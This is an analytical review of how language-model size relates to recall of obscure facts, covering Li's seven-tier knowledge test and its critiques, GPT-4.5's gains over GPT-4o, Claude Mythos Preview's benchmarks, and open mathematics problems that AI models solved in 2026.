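A network has to be trained on a fact many times to learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, networks stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as networks trained without junk, though the loss was small after 1,000. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, similar to a site's name on a web page, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

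Models trained on web text therefore probably miss most rare facts because more common material takes priority, well before the models reach their storage capacity. Gu and colleagues' experiments with planted biographies also suggest this.

### A test with seven levels of obscurity

Kandpal and colleagues had already found in 2023 that models answer a question more accurately if more training documents mention its subject, according to *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026). Li reports that Kandpal and colleagues also found accuracy on rare facts rose almost exactly in line with the logarithm of model size within BLOOM, a family of open models.

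In April 2026, Li extended the comparison to models from many developers with a test of 1,400 questions, 200 for each of seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Most of the difficult questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or from records of computer scientists and their work. GPT-5 wrote many of the easy questions but was little help with harder ones, because about 82% of its suggestions fell into the two easiest tiers whatever difficulty Li requested.

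Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third-weakest model answers it correctly and the second-weakest does not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the models could answer.

Li then tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. In the revised version of the paper, scores rise by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size explains 91% of the variance in scores.

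Part of this pattern follows from the design of the test. The five open reference models span a factor of about 2,000 in size, and the questions were sorted so that each model answers one tier more than the next smaller one. Each tier is worth a seventh of the total score, so the reference models alone imply a rise of about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. Models from 19 developers, most of which played no part in sorting the questions, are better evidence for the pattern because they fall close to the same line.

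For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the number used per token explained 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reanalysed Li's data in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, think the gap looks larger than it is, because most of these models use a similar number of parameters per token. But they confirmed that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters recalls facts like an ordinary model of that size, even if it uses only 37 billion per token. This agrees with Jelassi and colleagues' earlier comparison of models trained under the same conditions.

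Letting a model reason before answering added an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, and the benefit disappeared in the most obscure tier. Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one it hasn't stored.

### No clear progress at a fixed size

Under the Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves every 3.5 months. The law therefore predicts that, for models of the same size, scores on Li's test rise by 1.29 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li measured a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

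There may still have been some progress. At the upper end of the interval, a new model would know as much as a year-old one 1.8 times its size. But the data clearly rule out the Densing Law's prediction that it would match a year-old model almost 11 times its size. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis in several ways, including with separate baselines for each developer, and the monthly gain was always within 0.4 points of zero.

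Li also compared scores that developers had published on four other tests.

| Test | Open models compared | Variation in scores explained by size | Monthly gain at a fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |

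On GPQA Diamond, models of the same size improved by about 24 points a year, while on SimpleQA they hardly improved. Only ten models had SimpleQA scores, but phi-4 and its predecessor showed the same contrast.

Li's explanation is that better training can compress a reasoning skill but not an arbitrary fact. However, needing at least 9 bits to store each founding year would prevent progress only if models were already using nearly all their capacity, and Allen-Zhu and Li's figures suggest they aren't. Gu and colleagues also got a model to learn many more facts by changing only its training text. The flat trend may therefore mainly show that developers have concentrated on other abilities.

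### Weaknesses of the test

Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, is the paper's only author. In reply to Benjamin and Lawrence, Li said that AI agents had produced the paper, code, questions and website in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before publication.

The original scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer. According to the paper, a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised all negative scores to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot. Without the adjustment, models with fewer than a billion parameters averaged −0.39, compared with about 0.05 in Li's results. Scores for models with more than 500 billion parameters fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The adjustment made the line relating score to size much flatter, so a high score implied a far larger model.

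Benjamin and Lawrence also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong. For one question, which asked what country contains Cape Simpson, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. A quarter of the questions about researchers involved a name shared by at least two people with many citations.

These problems most affected Li's estimates for models whose size is secret. The original paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. After correcting both problems, Benjamin and Lawrence got 1.5 trillion, which they regard as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as a better estimate. Li agreed that the method can't yet reliably measure the size of closed models. The revised paper omits 89 faulty questions, no longer penalizes wrong answers, and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5. Even for open models,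 the 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

The revised scoring can underestimate a model's size because it counts declining to answer the same as not knowing. It estimates 892 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and only 236 billion for Opus 4.8, but Li attributes the drop to the later model declining more questions.

Neither version removes a bias in how Li selected the questions. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not, reasoning that it was probably ambiguous. This eliminated about 15% of the candidates, some of which may have been clear questions about facts that the smaller model had learned and the larger one had not, because their training texts differed. Dropping those questions removes evidence that size is an imperfect guide to knowledge, and so makes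 the scaling curve look cleaner. Li found that the fit barely changed when any one model was left out, but that check used the same selected questions, so it doesn't remove the bias.

The relationship between model size and knowledge of obscure facts is better supported than any estimate of a single model's size. Benjamin and Lawrence found a slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase in size in every reasonable group of open models they tried.

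### How often a fact appears in text

Whether models know a fact depends on more than how famous its subject is. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, Li's models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. For those with articles in five or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Most pages that mention a famous bridge don't give the year it opened, so its fame adds many more mentions of its name than of the date.

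Models are also more accurate on the founding years of academic journals, and less accurate on those of towns, than the subjects' prominence would suggest. Li's explanation is that bibliographies constantly pair journals with dates, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of one article. Use frequency is therefore a property of the individual fact, and it can be low even when the subject is famous.

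Smith and colleagues studied model size and topic frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared the 8,913 references with library databases, and another model judged their relevance. Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1.

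For 16 ordinary models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table shows the quality that the formula predicts.

| Publications on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
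|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The formula explains 60% of the variation across models and topics. Model size alone explains 42%, and the number of publications adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences in training, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23.

In the formula, multiplying the number of parameters by ten improves recall as much as multiplying the number of publications by about 1,600. The frequency of an individual fact may matter more than this suggests, because a larger literature mostly contains more papers, and any one of them may be no better known than a paper on a small topic.

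Citation counts come closer to measuring how often text mentions a particular paper. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models from four families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a drop of more than half in the median. Larger models therefore recall rarer papers, and their higher scores don't come only from making fewer mistakes about famous ones.

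Smith and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks store more facts than they have independent directions. The representations overlap, so retrieving one fact also picks up interference from others. Repeated exposure to a fact strengthens its signal, and a larger network has more directions and therefore less interference. A model recalls a fact if its signal is strong enough to stand out from the interference. The researchers acknowledge that their data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

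They also point to a similarity with the quantization model. The frequency of scholarly concepts falls with rank, with an exponent of 1.23, close to the 1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured for clusters of predictions in Pythia. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the Pythia figure was imprecise and the exponent for scholarly concepts ranged from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics.

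The study's first author co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four authors validated the service for the paper and found that it never accepted a fabricated reference but rejected some real ones. Neither this study nor Li's controlled how the models were trained, which is a more basic limitation. Larger models may also have had more or better training text, so the experiments with planted facts remain the stronger evidence that size itself improves recall.

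In the January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud observes that language models could not describe the 2023 quantization paper until late 2025. Li has long asked new models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly named 19 challenges from 2023. The newer models may have been larger than their predecessors, but they could also have been trained on newer text that mentioned the paper and the contest more often.

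### Looking facts up instead

A model that can search the web doesn't need to store every fact it uses. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, recalled few of the books in the Kitab test but found most of them when it had reference documents. According to Li's summary of a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues, retrieving documents worked for less popular facts that models failed to recall from memory.

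A model would have to be very large to store everything. Li cites an estimate from *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* that memorizing all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than the models they tested. They recommend retrieval for topics this rare.

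One reader of Benjamin and Lawrence's critique expects that training on the most obscure knowledge won't be worth the cost. If developers agree, future models could get larger without learning many more rare facts, and Li's test would underestimate their size.

Search works best when someone already knows what to look for. Every question in Li's test names its subject, so a model with a search engine could look up Tadekho Hill. But knowledge is also useful when nobody has asked a question. An editor who knows that a bridge opened in 1932 will notice that a photograph of traffic crossing it can't date from 1928, while one who doesn't has no particular reason to check. A model could look up every claim in an article, but checking 200 claims at 1,000 tokens per search would take 200,000 tokens.

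It is also hard to search for something without knowing its name. Suppose an engineer is stuck on an inequality that statisticians proved decades ago in different notation. A search using the engineer's own terms may find nothing, but someone who remembers the statistical result might recognize the inequality at once. Stored knowledge can also help a reader judge which of two conflicting sources is more likely to be right.

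Neither study measured these uses of knowledge. A search engine could supply most of the founding years and subfields in Li's test, so a model can gain 16 points on it without becoming much more useful to anyone who can search the web.

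## GPT-4.5 and the larger models that followed it

Companies usually change a model's size, training text and later training together, so comparing two commercial models rarely shows the effect of size. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest to an exception. OpenAI gave it far more pretraining than GPT-4o, but did not give it the reinforcement learning that teaches a reasoning model to work through a problem before answering.

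The two models are otherwise fairly similar. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, reports that they accept the same kinds and amount of input. Their training text ends at the same date, which *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives as October 2023, so any extra knowledge in GPT-4.5 doesn't come from newer text. In the model's system card, a report on its training and tests, OpenAI (2025) describes the later training as similar to GPT-4o's, with fine-tuning on example answers and on people's preferences. But the models differ in more than pretraining, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) also mentions training data derived from smaller models and changes to the architecture.

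### How much larger GPT-4.5 was

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model and credited more compute and data, but published no figures for parameters, training tokens or compute. Its staff were slightly more specific in a later discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. By their convention, each whole number in a GPT name stands for a 100-fold increase, so half a number would be about tenfold. The company's chief system architect also spoke of "aiming for another 10x jump", which describes a target rather than a measured increase.

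Everything more precise comes from outside the company:

- Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left a year earlier, put the pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, as Willison reports.
- Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* guesses at five times the parameters and twice the data. That would mean 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion in use for each token.
- *How to update if pre-training is dead* gets about 3×10²⁶ FLOP by supposing that OpenAI ran 100,000 chips for three months at 40% of their maximum speed.

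It isn't clear what "ten times" refers to. The figure may include better methods as well as more computation, because the first version of the system card, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*, mentioned an improvement in computational efficiency over GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 may also have used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, because GPT-4o came out more than a year after GPT-4. One reader of Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* (2025) thinks that models like GPT-4o may have used four to five times as much compute as GPT-4, and that GPT-4.5 used only three to four times as much as they did. In the quantization model with α = 0.34, the last skills GPT-4.5 learned would then be about twice as rare as the last skills GPT-4o learned, instead of three to five times as rare.

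### What improved

The table shows scores that OpenAI published, in percent. The last column gives the fall in the failure rate from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 | 39% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 38% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 30% |
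| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 19% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 | 11% |

GPT-4.5 improved most on factual recall and science, and least on code. This is what one would expect from Roberts and colleagues' experiments, in which factual questions benefited more from extra parameters than code did. But OpenAI also enlarged the training text, so the table can't show whether the extra parameters or the extra text helped.

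The improvement in recall is unlikely to be an artefact of the scoring. A model can make fewer false statements by declining to answer, but both models answered almost every question on SimpleQA, where correct and false answers add up to 100% for GPT-4o and 99.6% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was right far more often. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports accuracy of 78% for GPT-4.5, 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for the reasoning model o1.

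The loss fell much less. Losses published in late 2026 were 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 3% higher, at 0.902, for o3, which is roughly level with GPT-4o. The choice of test text may be one reason for the contrast. OpenAI's staff said in the same discussion that their internal code is the best text for measuring loss, because they know that no model has trained on it. Knowing more people and dates would barely lower the loss on code.

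The AIME score almost quadrupled, which looks like a new ability but could also come from greater reliability. If a typical problem takes ten steps and errors are independent, raising the success rate per step from 79% to 90% would produce the whole increase. GPT-4.5 didn't learn the answers from its pretraining text, which ended before the exam took place in February 2024.

### A smaller model that reasons

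OpenAI has not published the size of o3-mini, but it must be smaller than GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model. On AIME, o3-mini solved 87% of the problems, more than twice as many as GPT-4.5, and it also did better on GPQA. On SimpleQA it answered only 15% of the questions correctly, fewer than half as many as GPT-4o. In the two coding tests, it did much better than GPT-4.5 on software repairs but much worse on freelance jobs, and OpenAI does not explain why.

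Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a model match another's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training match the results of $200 million of pretraining. Epoch AI calls the estimate rough and says it depends on the benchmark, and the scores above show that it varies widely. o3-mini could not reason its way to the facts that GPT-4.5 had stored, but its training helped far more on competition mathematics than OpenAI's largest pretraining run did.

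### What early users noticed

According to Willison, Karpathy found everything a little better in GPT-4.5 but had trouble pointing to examples. Karpathy put the overall improvement at about 20% and compared it to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He then posted pairs of answers to five prompts, without saying which model wrote which, and asked people to vote. The majority preferred the older model's answer on four of the five.

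OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, but only on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the set. Mowshowitz thought it had better taste and more detailed knowledge, but advised readers to use other models for reasoning or code. It did worse than o1 on long tasks set by the evaluator METR. Interconnects had expected the effects of a model this size to be obvious, but found them hard to notice in use.

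OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $15 for o1 and $2.50 for GPT-4o. To choose GPT-4.5, a customer had to consider it enough better than GPT-4o to justify paying 30 times as much, even though a cheaper model was already better at mathematics.

### Rare skills and muted reactions

In a January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud offers an explanation for such reactions. If the skills a larger model adds are rare, most people seldom ask for anything that needs them, while a specialist whose field requires them notices a large gain.

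Suppose the new skills improve one answer in 500 for a typical user. Someone who asks ten questions a day would benefit about once every seven weeks, and a test with five prompts would have a 1% chance of including a question where the skills help. A historian of a small country might need them for one question in 20, and would benefit every other day at the same rate of asking. SimpleQA is more like the historian's questions than the typical user's, because it asks for facts that are hard to recall. Karpathy's prompts, judging by readers' descriptions, asked for things like poems and stand-up comedy, which need few obscure facts.

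The explanation is probably incomplete. If GPT-4.5 had been better on only one query in 500, OpenAI's testers would have split almost evenly. They preferred it 57% to 63% of the time, so something changed in many ordinary answers. It may have been tone, which OpenAI trained for separately and which has little to do with scale.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's article raises a more serious objection. GPT-4's advantages over GPT-3.5 were also in obscure or tricky questions, but people who looked for examples easily found them and shared them widely. When people looked again in 2025, they mostly produced arguments about taste. The rarity of the improvements can explain why casual users didn't notice them, but not why people who searched for them found so little.

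Other readers replied that GPT-4o was the wrong model to compare against. When GPT-4 appeared, it was far ahead of earlier models, but by 2025 many models of intermediate ability had filled that gap. The same increase in scale may look smaller when people have already seen most of the steps in between. Interconnects adds that OpenAI had probably trained the latest GPT-4o partly on GPT-4.5's outputs. If so, voters in Karpathy's poll were comparing GPT-4.5 with a model that had already gained, through distillation, some of the qualities they were looking for.

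An Interconnects essay written before GPT-4.5 came out argued that larger models express more nuance than smaller ones with similar scores, and that the difference may be too fine to measure. That may be true, but the difference is weak evidence of a skill if no test detects it and voters in a blind poll don't prefer the larger model's answers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which showed much larger gains. Anthropic gave access only to partners working on cyber defence because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The table compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, using scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

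| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3 | 97.6 | 96% |
| GraphWalks (tracing links through very long inputs) | 38.7 | 80.0 | 67% |
| SWE-bench Pro (large software repairs) | 53.4 | 77.8 | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.3 | 94.5 | 37% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 40.0 | 56.8 | 28% |
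| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 91.1 | 92.7 | 18% |

GPT-4.5 improved most on recall and least on code, while Mythos Preview improved most on long tasks where many steps must all succeed. GraphWalks is the clearest example because it requires no rare knowledge. The model receives a huge list of connections between meaningless labels and must find every label a set number of steps from a starting point. The small gains on GPQA and MMMLU are weaker evidence, since Opus 4.6 already answered more than 90% of those questions correctly and some of the rest may be faulty.

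Memorization doesn't explain the gains. The USAMO, the US high-school math olympiad, took place after the model's training data ended. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. For the software tests, Anthropic removed every problem that any of the models might have memorized, and even with a strict filter, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

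It is less clear whether the model knows more facts. Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any Claude model on three tests of obscure knowledge, but those scores are calculated by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. A model can therefore score higher by declining to guess, and Anthropic interprets the results as a sign of better calibration.

The model still had some weaknesses in common skills. One employee asked it for a technical tutorial, found errors and asked for a triple check, which turned up four more, including a function the model had invented. In another session, it gave two confident but contradictory answers to a question that a single test could have settled, and ran the test only when the user asked. Checking a claim before stating it is useful in almost any kind of work, so rarity can't be why the model hadn't mastered it.

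### What Anthropic attributed to size

None of these results can be credited to size. Anthropic says the training included web text, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models and substantial post-training, but it gives no parameter count or compute figure. Estimates from tests of obscure facts are too imprecise to substitute for those figures.

Anthropic looked into why progress had sped up. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score. It then fitted one line to the scores of its best models before a chosen date and another to the scores of those after it. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on the date. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks are still hard enough to measure models this capable.

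Anthropic interviewed the staff involved to find out whether AI assistance had accelerated its work, and concluded that AI had not sped it up much. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret. "Human research" could include a way to train larger models, better data, better reinforcement learning or all of these.

Results from other companies make it even harder to attribute these skills to scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the USAMO, almost the same as Mythos Preview, but only 21.4% on GraphWalks, well below Opus 4.6. If both abilities came mainly from size, they should have risen together. The gap more likely comes from differences in what each company trained its models to do.

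*Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods of Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools by November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, up from Mythos Preview's 64.7% in April. Nobody outside the company can say whether a larger network contributed to this improvement.

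OpenAI's models pose the same problem. In 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 fell much faster that year than before. A large increase in pretraining could explain this, but so could better training text.

Beren Millidge argued in August 2026 that better data, such as added mathematical text, can produce the kind of jump that users would expect from a much larger network. Millidge also expects mathematics scores to depend less on predicting web text as models improve, which makes data curation more important at the frontier than it was for GPT-3.

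### A larger base for reinforcement learning

GPT-4.5's scores may understate the value of its pretraining, because OpenAI tested it without the reasoning training that would have benefited most from it. The company described such models as a stronger foundation for reasoning. Interconnects draws the same conclusion from DeepSeek's work, in which reinforcement learning failed on two smaller models but succeeded on larger ones.

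The AIME scores show how this could work, because reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward. At the start of training, GPT-4.5 would earn a reward on 37% of AIME problems and GPT-4o on 9%. The ratio between their success rates grows on longer tasks. If a task were as hard as solving five such problems in a row, and the problems were independent, GPT-4.5 would succeed about once in 150 attempts and GPT-4o about once in 144,000. A modest advantage in pretraining could then determine whether reinforcement learning can get started. But better data can provide the same advantage, as DeepSeek found with a small model specialized in mathematics.

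OpenAI had practical reasons not to train GPT-4.5 for reasoning. Epoch AI points out that this training takes many experiments, that each costs more on a larger model, and that OpenAI faced pressure from competitors to release something soon. A model with several trillion parameters also did not fit in the memory of one server in 2024, and splitting it across many servers slows down the long answers that reasoning requires. *How to update if pre-training is dead* calculates that one rack of next-generation chips could hold 7 trillion parameters.

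OpenAI has not released a model that combines GPT-4.5's pretraining with o3's reinforcement learning. On one index of general capability, GPT-4o scores 127. Reinforcement learning on a model with about the same pretraining loss produced o3, which scores 149, and more pretraining without it produced GPT-4.5, which scores 137. If the two gains simply added up, the combined model would score about 159. A higher score would mean that a larger base model makes reinforcement learning more productive, and a lower one would mean that a model partly learns the same things from both methods.

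## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI models solved many open mathematical problems, including the most famous one in mathematics. The answers appeared in no text, so a model could not have found them only by memorizing more obscure facts than its predecessors. A proof can still depend on obscure knowledge, so the kind of skill each result required matters as much as the result.

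### Forgotten papers in 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" number 339 by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then listed ten such finds. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, went on to announce solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems in a post that was later deleted, according to Futurism.

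Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) explains that "open" on the website means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper with a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers Bloom didn't know.

Finding existing solutions in old papers took rare knowledge, and it was helpful because an old paper may answer a question in different words. But it produced no new mathematics, and people had been making similar finds for years. Quanta Magazine (2026) counts 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's list between January 2024 and August 2025, some of which had been solved years before. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that models helped most with tasks like reviewing literature.

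In January 2026, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto and a friend used GPT-5.2 and the Aristotle system to produce the first autonomous solution of an Erdős problem, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. Some people concluded that Erdős's problems were trivial and had survived only because nobody had tried them. In April, Bloom responded with a list of ten that mathematicians had studied intensively, and an AI model solved one of them a month later.

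### The unit distance conjecture

The problem on Bloom's list is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős saw that a finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, a point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance one, because 3² + 4² = 5² makes some diagonal steps exactly one unit long. With a well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

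An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. It showed that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026).

The advantage appears only with enormous numbers of points. For a billion points, n^0.014 is about 1.3, and for 10^100 points it is about 25. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement built in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 pairs. A square grid has more pairs (7,632) with fewer points (1,296). Experiments with small arrangements would therefore have suggested that Erdős was right.

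Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, which form grids in many dimensions, and projected the points onto the plane. It showed that suitable number systems exist by using theorems that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well, but that hardly anyone had expected to matter for a question about points on a plane.

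Mathematicians disagree about how original the proof was. Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The number theorist Arul Shankar, who studied the proof for OpenAI, thinks it shows that models can have original and ingenious ideas.

Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second would be to generalize the best known construction. A third would be to try a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems while keeping certain primes small. More hints might be needed, but Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short.

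The third hint is less obvious than it looks. Sawin points out that the most natural generalization uses one fixed number system and gives the same result as Erdős's grid, whichever system one picks. A mathematician who tried a few systems would see no sign that more complicated ones could help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample of this general type but gave up because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

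The proof needed specialized knowledge that many number theorists had. Very few of them were working on this problem, doubted the conjecture and were willing to spend weeks on an unpromising approach. The model's advantage came from combining broad knowledge with persistence. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much of the search was guided by insight and how much was trial and error.

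### A counterexample three lines long

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. Suppose that anyone who knows a map's output, and roughly where the input was, can work out the exact input. The conjecture stated that the output alone would then be enough. The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three others:

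(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0) for the input (0, 0, −1/4) and also for (1, −3/2, 13/2), so the output does not determine the input. Reversing the signs of the first two numbers in the second input gives a third input with the same output. The map's Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches space around a point, is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with a computer proof checker on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

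Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calculates that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel out for the determinant to be constant. Three general polynomials of the same degree as those in the map have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total, 120 each. Tao therefore considers brute force highly unlikely to find such a map.

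Mathematicians have since found a simpler way to understand it. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs lead to the same output. Someone who knows roughly what the linear polynomial was can identify the right factor and recover the exact input. The hard part is to restrict the polynomials so that the possible inputs correspond exactly to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that one restriction works, but doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

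This result looks different from the unit distance proof. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* contrasts it with results that combine distant fields. The answer doesn't rely on an obscure theorem, and checking it takes only a little algebra. The hard part was finding a structure that people had missed. The announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Because Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or the model's output at the time, outsiders could not tell whether Fable had understood the structure first or found the formula through a long, well-directed search.

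### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The clearest case of a new idea is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026. The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

Each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns, where "mod p" means that numbers wrap around at p. If all the equations can be true together, they are easy to solve, because one can choose a value for one unknown and work out the others from it. The conjecture states that if only 99% of them can be true together and p is large enough, finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof implies that, for many practical optimization problems, finding a better approximation than existing methods guarantee is also NP-hard.

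Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She said the proof uses a completely new construction. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that she spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture.

In their proofs, researchers in this field often write a possible solution in a redundant form, called a code, so that checking a few places is likely to reveal errors. Earlier attempts used two established codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, but the limitations of each blocked progress. The model devised a new tree-based code that avoids both sets of limitations. Moshkovitz describes it as "Hadamard with a noise test". She also identifies smaller ingredients that may be useful elsewhere, such as a simple quadratic function that behaves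 like a linear one.

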